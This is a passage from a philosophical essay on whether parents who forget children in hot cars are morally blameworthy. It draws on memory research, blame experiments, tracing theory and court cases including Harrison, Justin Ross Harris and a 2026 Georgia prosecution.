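With these numbers, a parent who has forgotten once is still about ten times as likely to be caring as uncaring, but a parent who has forgotten three times is about ten times as likely to be uncaring. This assumes the lapses are independent, which real lapses often aren't. A parent with a poor memory or a new baby who barely sleeps will also forget repeatedly, so repeated lapses don't prove that a parent is uncaring. They do clearly strengthen Smith's argument, but Weingarten reports no earlier incident of this kind involving Harrison.

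Harrison could have made every one of his calls and still dropped Chase off at day care, a stop he had to make before work. Having his mind on the calls therefore doesn't show that they mattered more to him than his son did. Ignoring a crying child to finish a call would show that the call mattered more at that moment.

### Slips

Santiago Amaya's work on slips offers a different explanation of what happened to Harrison. *Out of Habit* describes a slip as acting with one intention and inadvertently doing something else. For example, people write the wrong year on a cheque in early January, or drive by habit towards their old house just after moving.

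When someone drives to their old address by mistake, we don't conclude that they would rather live there. We can normally learn what people prefer from what they do on purpose, but not from their slips. Clarke reports Amaya's view that, in mistakes like the hot-car cases, the parents at no point prefer driving straight to work over dropping the child off first. If this is true of Harrison, he wanted Chase to be at day care when he set out, when he drove past the turning and when he was sitting in his office, but he failed to act on that preference.

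Amaya's account fits the facts better than a lapse of concern does. People who act on a weak concern can usually report some excuse or second thoughts afterwards, but parents who have forgotten a child report believing all day that they had left the child where they meant to. The account also explains why these deaths tend to happen when a routine changes, which a lack of love would not.

It does not fully settle the question, though. Clarke quotes a passage by Amaya and the philosopher John Doris, who write that people follow well-rehearsed routines when they fail to monitor what they are doing. A quality-of-will theorist can ask why Harrison wasn't monitoring himself more closely. If people who care more watch their own actions more closely, then a slip might indirectly show a lack of care. Psychologists have tested a similar idea.

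### Does it help if the intention matters?

Walter and Meier (2014), in *How important is importance for prospective memory?*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people typically remember an intention better when it is important. In one experiment they describe, participants had to remember to hang up a telephone receiver later in the session. The experimenter, Lia Kvavilashvili, told half of them that she was waiting for an important call. Very few of these participants forgot, whatever they had been doing in the meantime. Those who heard nothing about a call were much more likely to forget if they had been busy with something interesting.

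Three of the five studies in the review that offered rewards found better remembering. Walter and Meier also mention a news report about a man who forgot to book the church for his own wedding and then staged a bomb hoax there.

More recent studies give a better estimate of the effect's size. Psychologists often express it as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with the experimental treatment, after setting aside variation due to other factors in the design. By convention, .01 is small, .06 medium and .14 large.

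Blondelle, Quaglino and colleagues (2024), in *I Won't Forget to Do It If It's Important*, asked 96 young adults to judge whether colours matched and to press a special key whenever any of six words appeared. They told one group that remembering would help future patients, offered a second group €10, and gave a third both incentives. All three groups remembered better than a fourth group with no incentive, and the effect was large (.14). The three groups also became slower at judging colours, which suggests they remembered by keeping some of their attention on the words.

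In *High Social Motivation Can Promote Time-Based Prospective Memory Performance*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 92 students press a key after a minute. A weak motive, helping to prepare a future experiment, made no difference. Students who believed that the experimenter's graduation depended on them did better, and the overall effect was medium-sized (.08). Zhou and colleagues excluded from the analysis seven people who had completely forgotten about the key. This is reasonable for studying timing, but it removes the failures that most resemble Harrison's.

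Guo, Gan and Li (2024) found the largest effect, in *The effect of impulsive personality traits on prospective memory*. When the task was unimportant, people remembered between 65% and 76% of the time, depending on how impulsive they were. When it was important, the more and less impulsive groups both remembered about 85% of the time (partial eta squared .31).

So caring does help people remember, and forgetting is at least slight evidence that something mattered less to the person. This gives Smith's argument some support. But the experiments count against the premise that people who care enough always remember, because Guo and colleagues' participants missed about one in seven occasions even when the task was important.

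A defender of the premise will rightly object that a laboratory task is trivial compared with a child's life, and parents do far better than people in laboratories. If parents make a billion drives a year with a small child in the back and unknowingly leave 9,000 children behind, the higher of the two guesses in the discussion of Balfour, that is only about one in every 110,000 drives. We would expect a rate that low if love protects children extremely well but not perfectly.

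After the test in Blondelle and colleagues' study, participants rated how important the memory task had been to them. The four groups gave nearly the same ratings, a little over 4 out of 5, yet the group without an incentive forgot more often. This suggests that how well people remember a task isn't a reliable measure of how much they value it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the groups were small and people's ratings of their own motives are rough.

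The attention that incentives produce is also hard to sustain. Participants could watch for a word or a clock for a few minutes because they had little else to think about. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody can do this over long intervals, when people have to rely on outside reminders instead. Parents on a commute usually rely on habit and on the child making a noise.

By ordinary standards, Harrison almost certainly cared enough about Chase. Chase might well have lived if Harrison had been thinking about him throughout the drive. But on the quality-of-will view, blame depends on whether Harrison cared as much as a father should, and a good father often thinks about something else while his child sleeps. A critic could define caring enough as caring as much as it would have taken to remember. Every parent who forgets would then care too little by definition, even those who adored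 their child by any ordinary standard, and saying that Harrison cared too little would add nothing to the fact that he forgot.

### Two verdicts on a father who cared

Weingarten describes Lyn Balfour pushing through a crowd during a break in Harrison's trial, throwing her arms round his neck and whispering that he had been a good, loving father and must not be ashamed. Months later, Harrison told Weingarten that his wife had forgiven him and that this made him feel even worse, "because I can't forgive me." Philosophers who accept that such parents care about their children also disagree about whether Balfour or Harrison is right.

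Matthew Talbert keeps the requirement of bad will and concludes that parents like Harrison are not to blame. In a passage that Montminy quotes, he writes that if faulty concern plays no part in explaining why someone forgot, he doesn't see how the offended reactions involved in blame could apply. Gideon Rosen reaches a similar conclusion about many cases of negligence. According to Clarke, Rosen thinks the person in these cases fails to think of something because of a glitch in a mental process, which reveals nothing objectionable about the person's concerns.

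Their verdict ties blame to something most of us recognise as blameworthy, and it is merciful to parents. It also has drawbacks. If Talbert and Rosen are right, Harrison's guilt is as misplaced as that of Williams's truck driver, and Carol Harrison could comfort her husband but not forgive him, because there was nothing to forgive. The many people who blame these parents without thinking them callous would also be making a mistake, which Talbert has to explain. He suspects that they read disrespect into the harm.

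Julie Tannenbaum has tried to reduce these problems. As Clarke describes her view, a well-meaning person can fail to meet an obligation without doing anything wrong, which she calls a "mere moral failure". Such a person may owe the victim something and may be right to feel bad. The right feeling is neither guilt nor the regret of a blameless truck driver, and Tannenbaum thinks we have no name for it. Mark Warschauer, the California professor, also told Weingarten that "we lack a term" for the event itself.

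Clarke agrees that the father cared but doesn't think blame requires bad will. He argues that a child has a claim on a parent not to come to this kind of harm, and a parent who leaves him in a hot car fails to meet that claim. The child has therefore suffered a wrong, not merely a misfortune, and the parent who wronged him has done wrong. The parent also had all the information he needed and has no excuse, so it is fitting for him to feel guilty and ask for forgiveness.

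Clarke's main example comes from Gary Watson's *Raz on Responsibility* (2016). A father plans to drop his baby off at the child-care centre on a scorching summer morning. She has just started there, and he has never taken her on his way to campus before. She sleeps quietly in the back while he thinks about his morning lecture, as he usually does, and he forgets her. Watson describes no fault in the father's love for the baby or in what he cares about more generally.

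In a passage that Clarke quotes, Watson rejects criminal punishment for parents like this one and says that everyone concerned has strong reason to forgive them. But he adds that "there is something to forgive", and he doubts that parents who feel terrible guilt are necessarily making a mistake. This position is attractive because it explains how the judge could be right to acquit Harrison and Harrison could also be right to feel guilty. It also takes Carol Harrison's forgiveness at face value, since forgiving someone is different from telling them they did nothing wrong.

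The doubtful step in Clarke's argument is the move from wronging the child to being to blame for it. John, who mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, may have failed to meet a claim Mary had on him, but we don't blame him if he had no way of knowing what the button did. So even when someone has been wronged, we have to ask whether the person who did it has an excuse, and Clarke and Talbert disagree about whether forgetting is one.

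Clarke replies that the two cases are very different, because John lacked the information, while the father knew that his baby was in the car and was able to remember it. Clarke says that "I forgot" may show that the father meant no harm, but it doesn't excuse him. Calling the lapse a glitch doesn't help, since the word already implies that the father was not at fault. Clarke adds that we give people credit for succeeding when their faculties happen to serve them well, so it is unclear why we shouldn't blame them when their faculties fail. This comparison is weaker for something as routine as dropping a child at day care, because hardly anyone gives parents credit for that.

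Clarke's verdict also has a problem. Resentment usually includes the complaint that the other person didn't care about you, and if the father cared, nobody can make that complaint on the baby's behalf. Clarke replies that there are different kinds of blame, and that blame need not imply that the person acted from ill will. We can still complain that the father should have remembered, which is fair but sounds more like a criticism of his performance than of him.

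It is also hard to see where this kind of blame stops. Clarke himself does not morally blame an attentive, well-meaning person who drops a valuable vase. He treats dropping the vase as a pure error of performance, but forgetting a plan as a failure of rationality and, in that sense, a fault of the will. Suppose Harrison had stumbled while carrying Chase downstairs, and Chase had died from the fall. If Amaya is right about slips, the stumble and the forgetting are much alike. In both, a father knows what he wants to do, never stops wanting it, and fails to do it. Anyone who would blame Harrison for forgetting but not for stumbling has to explain why only the forgetting is a fault of the will.

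## Justin Ross Harris, 2014: do people blame because they suspect a bad motive?

The prosecution did not claim that Miles Harrison had left his son in the car on purpose, but prosecutors in Georgia did claim this about Justin Ross Harris. A jury convicted him of murder in 2016. The state's highest court overturned the conviction in 2022 because jurors had seen extensive evidence about his affairs that should have been excluded. Some philosophers think that people who blame a parent for an honest lapse make a similar mistake, by assuming a bad attitude that nobody has shown to exist.

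### The morning of 18 June

Harris, 33, worked as a web developer for Home Depot near Atlanta. On most mornings he dropped off his 22-month-old son, Cooper, at the company's day care. The fullest public account of 18 June 2014 comes from Georgia's chief justice, David Nahmias (2022), in *Harris v. State*. Harris and Cooper were running late that day and stopped for breakfast at a Chick-fil-A. Harris later said that he kissed Cooper while putting him in the car seat at about 9:20am.

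The office was 0.6 miles away. After a U-turn, Harris had to turn left almost at once for the day care or go straight for work. A detective who repeated the drive reached that point in a little over a minute, on average. Harris went straight, parked, sat in the car for about half a minute and went in to work.

At 12:42pm, friends who had taken Harris to lunch dropped him beside his car. He opened the driver's door, tossed in a bag of lightbulbs and shut the door about two seconds later. At 3:16pm he texted his wife, Leanna, "When you getting my buddy." He drove away an hour later. After about two miles he pulled into a parking lot and lifted Cooper out of the car. Cooper had died of heatstroke. Witnesses heard Harris yell "What have I done?", and police arrested him that day.

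### What could tell forgetting from intent

The two sides largely agreed about what Harris did but disagreed about what he knew when he shut the car door. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to be free of his wife and child to pursue other women, while his lawyers argued that he forgot the child was in the car.

Evidence helps settle such a dispute only if it is more likely on one side's story than on the other's, and much of the evidence against Harris was not. A father who thought his son was at day care would send the text about "my buddy", but so would a murderer who wanted to look like that father. The parking space was in view of people walking past all day, which is odd if Harris had something to hide. But the more secluded spaces along the tree line stayed in the shade longer, so a murderer might have avoided them.

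Signs of preparation would have been better evidence. Prosecutors offered several, but most had ordinary explanations. Harris had visited an online forum for people who don't want children, but only after a friend mentioned it in a group chat, and he called it "grossness". He had looked up what prison is like around the time he told a friend he had just finished a season of a prison drama. Experts for both sides examined his devices and found no search about children in hot cars. Five days before the death he had opened a video by a vet about how hot a parked car gets, but he told the police about that himself.

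His other messages and searches were mixed evidence of a motive. On the evening of 17 June he looked at a resort for two adults and no children, but after midnight he looked up child passport fees for a family cruise. From the restaurant he wrote to a stranger on Whisper, an anonymous messaging app, "I love my son and all but we both need escapes." About an hour later he told another stranger that his son was "awesome".

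The physical evidence was stronger for the prosecution. The top of Cooper's car seat was 3.5 inches from the back of the driver's seat. Witnesses disagreed about whether his head showed above it, and nobody could establish whether Cooper was awake. Harris also didn't mention his lunchtime visit to the car in his account to the police.

If Harris forgot Cooper, he did so within a minute or so of strapping him in. Gene Brewer, a memory expert who testified for the defence, said that prospective memory can fail in seconds, which is consistent with the experiments in which busy students forgot what they intended to do almost at once. Forgetting also fits Harris's routine. He usually dropped Cooper off before buying his own breakfast, so on a normal day he drove from that restaurant straight to the office. But Brewer conceded that he had never seen a case quite like this one, and that several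 things might have reminded Harris, including the trip to the car after lunch.

Police and bystanders also testified about how Harris behaved beside his son's body in the parking lot. One officer had written that he was "acting hysterical" and explained in court that "acting" meant he was not genuine. A bystander told the jury that his frantic state had not seemed sincere, although three weeks after the death she had told an interviewer that there was "nothing suspicious at all". She may have kept her doubts to herself the first time, but it is at least as likely that two years of news about a murder charge changed how she remembered his screaming.

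Nahmias concluded that a rational jury could have convicted on the properly admitted evidence, but he called that evidence "far from overwhelming" on malice.

### From character to motive

Prosecutors said the motive was that Harris wanted sex with many women, his marriage got in the way, and Cooper kept him in the marriage. Nobody disputed the first claim, yet prosecutors called twelve witnesses and produced hundreds of messages to prove it. Nahmias counted only four messages supporting the third. Harris had sent them to three strangers on Whisper, the last one nearly three months before Cooper's death. When one stranger asked why he didn't get divorced, he answered "Kid". Nahmias seems to have left out one woman's testimony that Harris had said he would leave his wife if it were not for Cooper. She also testified that he had called Cooper his life.

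Even with all three steps in place, the motive is strange. Harris was already having affairs. As Nahmias observed, men who find marriage an obstacle normally cheat or divorce, and killing a small child does not normally make it easier to meet women.

Georgia's rules of evidence forbid prosecutors to use a defendant's bad character to argue that he acted in keeping with it. Prosecutors may use his other acts to prove a motive, unless the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the acts' value as evidence. Nahmias thought the jury was entitled to see the messages Harris sent on the day of the death, because they bore on his state of mind. The messages could also have helped the defence, since a man flirting with several people by phone after a short night is tired and distracted.

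But jurors also saw sexual messages to four minors and nine full-page sexual photographs, and heard that Harris had paid for sex three times. The judge had refused to hold a separate trial for Harris's sexual offences against one of the girls. Nahmias wrote that this evidence led the jury towards a different question, "what kind of man is Appellant?" A juror disgusted by the answer might convict without being sure that Harris knew Cooper was in the car.

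The jury deliberated for almost three and a half days and found Harris guilty on every count on 14 November 2016. The judge sentenced him to life without parole, plus 32 years. On 22 June 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn the convictions for the crimes against Cooper. Rankin (2022) reported in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that the convictions over the messages to the girl stood, with their 12-year sentence. All nine justices thought the evidence was sufficient to convict, according to AP's *Murder conviction overturned in Georgia hot car death case* (2022), but they disagreed over what the jury should have seen. The dissenters argued that the affairs must have been important evidence of motive, because prosecutors added the charge of malice murder only after discovering them. Nahmias replied that prosecutors had accused Harris from the first day of harming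 Cooper deliberately.

The court left prosecutors free to try Harris again, but after an 11-month review they decided not to, so a jury is now unlikely to decide whether he forgot his son. Tim Darnell of Atlanta News First quoted their explanation that "crucial motive evidence" was no longer available. The ruling had excluded only part of the motive evidence, so their decision suggests that the case depended heavily on that part. ABC News' *Georgia father freed from prison 10 years after his toddler died* reported that Harris left prison in June 2024. His lawyers have always maintained that the death was an accident.

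### Two theories of why people blame the forgetful

If the jurors were wrong, it was because they treated their disgust at Harris as evidence of what he knew. Matthew Talbert thinks a parent who cared enough is not to blame, and he suspects that something similar happens when people blame parents who clearly did forget.

In a passage that Clarke quotes, Talbert says that people depend on one another and need to know who regards them with contempt or indifference. We may be so alert to disrespect that we sometimes see it where there is none. Forgetting is likely to prompt this mistake because it causes harm, harm often comes from disregard, and the cause of the lapse is usually unclear. Observers then assume a cause morally worse than the real one, "at least when evidence to the contrary is absent". The newspaper readers who wondered whether Harrison had ever wanted a child fit this description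 well.

Neil Levy, one of the philosophers who press the regress argument, has a different explanation. Human survival depended on cooperation, but under many conditions each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Punishing defectors reduces that advantage. Levy proposes that blame evolved to pick out people who defect on purpose, because someone who fails by accident is not especially likely to defect later. On his view, we are all implicitly committed to the theory that people are directly to blame only for harm they intended or foresaw. But we can't see other people's intentions, so we have to judge by their actions and the results. A child's death in a hot car triggers the disposition to blame, which may persist after we have accepted that the parent meant no harm.

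If Talbert is right, people who blame a forgetful person should also think that the person cared too little, whereas if Levy is right, they may blame the person while knowing that the person cared.

### Testing whether care matters

Murray and colleagues ran three experiments in 2019 that are relevant to this question. Participants recruited online read about a man named Randy who forgets something he has agreed to do. In the first two experiments, Randy's wife asks him to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake on his way home. The only shop that sells them is on his route, but he drives past it, and by the time he gets home it has closed. In the third, he forgets to submit a form his employer requires before paying for a conference trip.

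Each participant read one of four versions. Randy cared either a lot or a little about the task, and he either had just received upsetting news or was distracted by something milder. In the second experiment, for example, he thinks either that a birthday cake is very important or that the party will be fine without one. The upsetting news was that he was losing his job or, in the third experiment, that his father was in hospital with chest pain. Participants then rated Randy's fault, how much his wife or boss should blame him and how guilty he should feel, on scales from 1 to 7.

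The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, the measure used earlier for the effect of incentives on memory.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 281 | 399 | 387 |
| Care: effect on fault | .027 | .014 | .009* |
| Care: effect on blame | .033 | .034 | .003* |
| Care: effect on guilt | .016 | .017 | .029 |
| Stress: effect on fault | .019 | .088 | .292 |
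| Stress: effect on blame | .048 | .152 | .360 |
| Stress: effect on guilt | .013* | .113 | .296 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Participants blamed Randy somewhat less when he cared, but the difference was always small. Upsetting news reduced blame far more, especially in the third experiment. Care had a significant effect on most of the ratings, although Murray and colleagues had predicted it would have none and the paper's abstract reads as if they had found none.

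Ratings also stayed fairly high when Randy cared. Clarke describes them as generally well above the midpoint in all three experiments. Murray and colleagues report, more cautiously, that average ratings were above the midpoint in the first experiment and that participants in the other two thought Randy was at least somewhat responsible.

This is a problem for Talbert, because participants recognized that the caring Randy cared. In the second experiment they rated his concern for the errand at about 5.8 out of 7, against about 2 for the Randy who didn't care. They rated his concern nearly the same whether milder news had distracted him (5.80) or he had learned he was losing his job (5.86), yet they blamed him more when the news was milder. That also weakens the reply that people treat stress as a clue to what someone values.

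### From a birthday cake to a dead child

The experiments show that people will blame someone for forgetting even when they believe he cared about the task. It is less clear how much this tells us about parents who forget children in hot cars.

Talbert's explanation is about observers who lack evidence that the person cared, but participants in the experiments were told explicitly that the person did. People who read a headline about a dead child are not told this. Talbert could therefore be right about many angry strangers but wrong about someone like Gary Watson, who finds something to forgive even in a father who cared.

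Participants may also have seen a different fault in Randy. They believed that he cared about the ingredients, but they could still have thought he cared too little about his wife. Murray and colleagues did not ask whether he cared enough about his promise to her.

Murray and colleagues chose tasks that nobody has a duty to care about. They point out that a parent can't excuse neglecting a child by saying they don't care about it. In a hot-car case, evidence of indifference would presumably increase blame a great deal, so the small effect of care on judgments about a cake probably doesn't carry over to judgments about parents.

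The blame may also be of a different kind. A wife who blames her husband for forgetting the ingredients may be mildly annoyed at a poor performance. The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson distinguishes this "skill blame" from moral blame, which involves guilt and indignation and which he reserves for people who care too little. Participants thought Randy should feel guilty, which suggests that they meant more than skill blame, though guilt over a cake must be fairly mild. Clarke replies that forgetting a child is unlike slipping up on a maths quiz, because someone has died. But high stakes don't by themselves turn a failure of skill into a moral fault, since a surgeon whose hand slips may also kill someone.

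### Clarke's replies

Clarke uses Murray and colleagues' results against Talbert, and adds Nelkin and Rickless's point that forgetful parents usually blame themselves severely and presumably haven't misread their own attitudes. This is a good objection to Talbert's theory as an account of all blame, because Harrison didn't have to guess at the cause of his son's death as an outsider would. It is weaker as evidence that such parents are to blame, since the blameless truck driver feels guilty too.

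The experiments don't count against Levy's view, because he expects people to go on blaming someone they know to be well-meaning. Clarke's first reply to him is that detecting cheats, punishing them and blaming them are separate. You can stop cooperating with a cheat to protect yourself, without wanting to punish them. We blame the dead, whom we can't punish, and we blame people for offences too small to deserve punishment. So even if we evolved to spot cheats, it doesn't follow that blame exists for that purpose.

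Clarke's second reply is that the purpose a disposition evolved for has no moral authority. Nobody thinks celibacy is wrong because it defeats the purpose of sex, or that handstands are wrong. So even if blame evolved to target deliberate defectors, blaming forgetful people need not wrong them. Levy seems to agree that we needn't follow the theory built into our dispositions, since he thinks nobody ought to be blamed for anything.

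That is convincing as far as it goes, but Levy's story could also weaken Clarke's view. Clarke defends that view partly by its agreement with everyday judgments. If a terrible outcome sets off blame whether or not the person deserves it, the blame these parents receive is poor evidence that they deserve it. Clarke could respond that the same history lies behind our judgments about cruel and dishonest people, which nearly everyone trusts. Levy can accept this because he rejects those judgments too, but Talbert can't, so he would need a reason to distrust our reactions to forgetting in particular.

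The evolutionary story also has a gap, because Levy assumes that an accidental failure is weak evidence of whether someone will be a good partner. That may be true of bad luck, but a person who often forgets is unreliable, and anyone who depends on a companion to keep watch at night has reason to care.

### Later experiments: control and prevention

People seem to regard forgetfulness as a flaw. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues had 240 people read about Randy, who burned a friend's birthday cake because his mind was elsewhere. Average blame was about 5.1 out of 7 when Randy could easily have brought his mind back to the cake, and about 3.7 when his thoughts were racing and he couldn't. In a second experiment, 255 people read about a man who missed his bus stop, and the corresponding averages were about 5.9 and 5.0. Whether the man was usually forgetful or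 usually conscientious made no detectable difference.

Further experiments suggested why. Participants took a forgetful man's lapse to reveal more about the kind of person he is, which increased blame. They also thought it was harder for him to control his thoughts, which reduced blame by about as much. Irving and colleagues did not vary how much the man cared, so they did not retest Talbert's idea. They again found that people blame a lapse more when they think the person could have avoided it.

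In a statistical analysis, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong also linked the extra blame people usually receive when they plead forgetfulness to participants' belief that the lapse was preventable. This suggests an alternative to Talbert's explanation. Observers who blame a forgetful parent may think the parent could have prevented the death, without supposing that the parent didn't care.

They could be wrong about that too. Harris told the police he had seen a news report about a father who had left a child in a car and now urged other parents to look again before walking away. Harris said he had done so ever since, because leaving Cooper in a hot car was his worst fear. He told an officer that he forgot to look on 18 June.

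## A Georgia mother, 2026: can the blame be traced to an earlier choice?

Harris's habit of looking back into the car was a precaution, and parents choose precautions while they still have the child in mind. Tracing theorists look for the fault in these earlier choices and reject the puzzle's claim that nothing culpable happened before the parent forgot. A death in Georgia in July 2026 is a good test of their view because lawyers on both sides have described the hours and days before it.

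### The second trip

On the morning of 29 July, a 29-year-old mother took her three children to day care on her way to work at a hospital in Lawrenceville, near Atlanta. Croft and Nettles (2026) reported the police account in *‘She forgot’: Lawrenceville police charge mother after baby’s hot car death*. The mother normally took the two older children in first and then went back to the car for her one-year-old son, but that day she did not go back for him. She parked at the hospital at about 6:55am, and the boy stayed in his car seat until police broke into the car at about 3:55pm and found him dead. An hour later the temperature inside was still 117°F (47°C).

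Her lawyer at the time, Tom Ford, told Silva (2026), in *Attorney says mother in Lawrenceville hot car death made ‘good faith’ mistake*, that she made two trips because her six-year-old is autistic and needs extra attention. He said she had been up at night with her teething baby while working 12-hour shifts, and that the baby fell asleep in the car. WSB-TV's *Attorney fights murder charge for mom in 1-year-old son’s hot car death* (2026) gives her shifts as nine hours and quotes Ford as saying that she lived with her children in a protected shelter. He said she had gone most of a week without real sleep.

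Police charged her with second-degree murder, which Ford says could mean 10 to 30 years in prison, and with second-degree cruelty to children. On 9 September a judge released her on a $5,000 bond to await trial under house arrest. The charges are unproven. The prosecutor, Megan Matteucci, accepted that the mother did not leave the boy on purpose but called leaving him a "negligent act".

Matteucci also gave a much fuller account of the morning, though the defence says it disputes "a lot" of it (Silva, 2026, *Mother charged in son's hot car death granted bond by Gwinnett judge*). According to Matteucci, the mother was on a call when she followed her older children into the day care, with her phone in one hand and a bag in the other. A worker asked where the baby was, and she answered that he would be in "in a minute". She checked in all three children on the day care's app. After at least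 five minutes inside, she drove to the hospital, still on the call, and hung up only when she got there.

If this is right, she was thinking of the baby no more than a few minutes before she drove away without taking him in. She would have forgotten quickly, but the students in Einstein and colleagues' experiments lost an intention within seconds. The app may have made things worse, because she had put a real check mark beside her son's name, like the mental one Balfour suspected.

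Matteucci told the judge that the mother had reminders all day, including a picture of the three children on her phone's lock screen. The picture is weak evidence of fault, for the same reason that the picture on Balfour's desk is. If the mother was at fault, the fault almost certainly came before she reached the hospital.

### What tracing requires

Drunk driving is the standard example of blame traced to an earlier choice. In *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009), Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. He could not have stopped in time, but he could have stayed sober, and everyone knows that drinking impairs driving. His responsibility for the pedestrian's injuries therefore traces back to his choice to drink at the party.

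Blame of this kind has two conditions:

1. The person is to blame for some earlier act or omission that led to the later failure.
2. At that earlier time, the person foresaw that it might lead to such a failure, or could reasonably have been expected to foresee it.

The blame can be traced to an earlier choice only if that choice was a fault and contributed to the death. The mother's son would not have died in the hospital's parking lot if she had never taken a job there, but taking a job is not a fault. Driving with an expired licence would have been a fault, but it would not have made her more likely to forget him.

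Philosophers disagree about the second condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require that the person actually foresaw the consequence, while others, including Fischer and Tognazzini, require only that it was reasonably foreseeable. Many also require foresight of an *increased* risk, which makes sense because a person who sees a tiny chance of disaster in everything she does has no reason to take a precaution on one occasion rather than another.

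### Tiredness, the phone and the routine

When Balfour's prosecutor blamed her for a late night and a long phone call, that was a tracing argument. Both have counterparts here.

Diamond lists lack of sleep among the things that weaken memory for intentions, so the mother's tiredness may well have contributed. It is harder to blame her for being tired, since a baby's teething, unlike Dan's drinking, is not a choice. She could perhaps have stayed at home that day, but as a single mother living in a shelter, she might have lost pay or even her job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers, including Levy, think we can blame people only if they believed they had an alternative.

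Her decision to drive tired is also only loosely linked to the later failure. The familiar danger of driving tired is a crash, so if she had fallen asleep at the wheel and hit someone, tracing her blame to that decision would be fairly convincing. But hardly anyone deciding whether they are fit to drive considers that they might forget a child in the back seat.

The phone call is a better candidate, because she could have ended it. Georgia has banned drivers from holding a phone since 2018, so a handheld call on the road would have been a fault in itself, though this ban, too, is mainly meant to prevent crashes. Most people have at some time forgotten something, such as their change in a shop, because they were talking, so a critic can say that a mother with a baby still in the car should have stayed off the phone until she had taken him out.

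Whether this works depends on who was calling and why, which Matteucci did not say, and on what the mother could have expected. Someone who says "in a minute" expects to act that soon, and few people guard against forgetting over so short a time. They would if they knew how quickly distraction can make them forget an intention, but that finding comes from memory laboratories and is not common knowledge.

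Neither side made much of the routine itself, though it is more closely connected to the death than the tiredness or the call. Every working day, the baby got to day care only if his mother remembered him after settling two other children. She had no second adult with her, and taking all three at once meant carrying a baby through a parking lot while watching a four-year-old and an autistic six-year-old. That is a reason for leaving him alone in the car for five minutes, though some people would still call it wrong. A parent who leaves a baby for a few minutes would more readily think of heat or a stranger than of forgetting to come back, and each morning that went well made the routine look safer.

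### Reminders and alarms she could have used

The remaining possible faults are omissions. Safety campaigns advise parents to put something they will need at work, such as a bag or even a left shoe, on the back seat beside the child. An alarm also reminds them, without relying on a new habit. Nobody has said publicly whether she used either. If she didn't, that might be the earlier fault.

It is hard to show that parents in general have a duty to buy an alarm. Caregivers' forgetting kills roughly one child for every 180,000 born in the United States. Suppose an alarm costs $50 and never fails, and every family buys one for each child:

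$50 × 180,000 = $9 million for each death prevented

That is less than the little over $13 million at which the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death, so an alarm is a sensible purchase. If it worked only half the time, the cost per death prevented would double to $18 million, which is more than the department's figure. Parents on a nurse's or nursing assistant's wages have many other sensible things to buy. A family that goes without an alarm has made an ordinary decision about a small risk, and it would be odd to call that negligent.

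Putting a bag on the back seat, by contrast, takes no longer than putting it on the front seat, so even a very small risk is a reason to do it. This makes the first condition of tracing much easier to meet. The second condition still applies, because a parent has to see that there is a risk to guard against.

### "It could never happen to me"

Many parents apparently don't believe they could forget a child in a car. Kids and Car Safety (2025) collected several surveys in a brief for a Florida appeal. In one, by Castle Williams and Andrew Grundstein, 52% of caregivers refused to believe that they ever could. About 84% thought that a certain type of parent, or some quality in a parent, made it more likely. Over a quarter said it was more likely to happen to "unfit parents", and another quarter pointed to circumstances such as having a job or a low income. In a different survey, by Erin Sartin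 and colleagues, 21% said others would see them as worse caregivers if they used preventive technology.

The group was arguing that courts should not punish forgetful caregivers, so it had a reason to choose studies that suggest the lapse is unforeseeable. Even by its own figures, nearly half of the caregivers in the first survey did not deny that they could forget. Parents who reported in the Safe Kids survey that they had lost awareness of a child during a drive know from experience that the lapse can at least begin.

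If tracing requires that parents actually foresaw the danger, it fails for a large share of them, because the danger has never seemed real to them. They can still be blamed on a view that requires only foreseeability, if they ought to have known better. Every summer brings warnings and news reports, and few parents near Atlanta can have missed the Harris trial. But most people learned from that trial that a jury thought Harris had murdered his son, so a parent who loves her children would not have taken it as a warning about herself.

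This is awkward for people who condemn forgetful parents as unfit. If many people share their view, loving parents will conclude that they are not at risk, which on the tracing view makes them less blameworthy when they forget. The brief similarly argues that prosecutions encourage parents to think they need no reminders. It has no direct evidence of this, though the survey answers are consistent with it.

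### Vargas's objection and the reply

The lack of foresight is a problem for tracing in general. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argued that many cases that seem suited to tracing don't meet the requirement that people be able to know where their conduct will lead. He thought philosophers could either give up tracing, revise their account of what people need to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

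His best-known case is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude to employees while laying them off and doesn't notice it. At 15, Jeff deliberately made himself obnoxious because he thought it would impress girls. We want to blame the adult Jeff, and his character can be traced to that decision, but a 15-year-old could not have foreseen that he would one day mistreat people he was firing.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee anything so specific. They describe the outcome in three ways:

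- Jeff fires these employees, on this day, in this manner.
- Jeff fires some employees somewhere, in a despicable way, because of his character.
- Jeff treats some people badly at some point because of his character.

The young Jeff could not have foreseen the first and probably not the second, but he could easily have foreseen the third, and they think that is enough. Similarly, people who get drunk are responsible for what they do while drunk, even though they cannot know the details beforehand.

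A similar list for the Georgia mother would begin with her leaving this baby in the hospital parking lot on 29 July, which she could not have foreseen. The second entry would be that she might one day forget a child in a car, and the last would be that her tiredness might lead to some mistake that harmed her children. She could surely have foreseen the last. If that were enough, we could trace her blame to an earlier choice, but we could do the same for nearly every tired parent and nearly every accident. The Internet Encyclopedia raises the same worry about whether it is enough to foresee a consequence as general as "causing something bad".

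There is a reason to accept the broad description for Jeff but not for her. Jeff could have prevented every kind of rudeness on the list by staying a decent person, so even with vague foresight he could foresee enough to know what to avoid. A tired mother may know that she might make some mistake, but she has no idea which one to guard against. She might leave the stove on, give the wrong dose of medicine, or miss a red light, and putting her bag on the back seat would prevent none of these.

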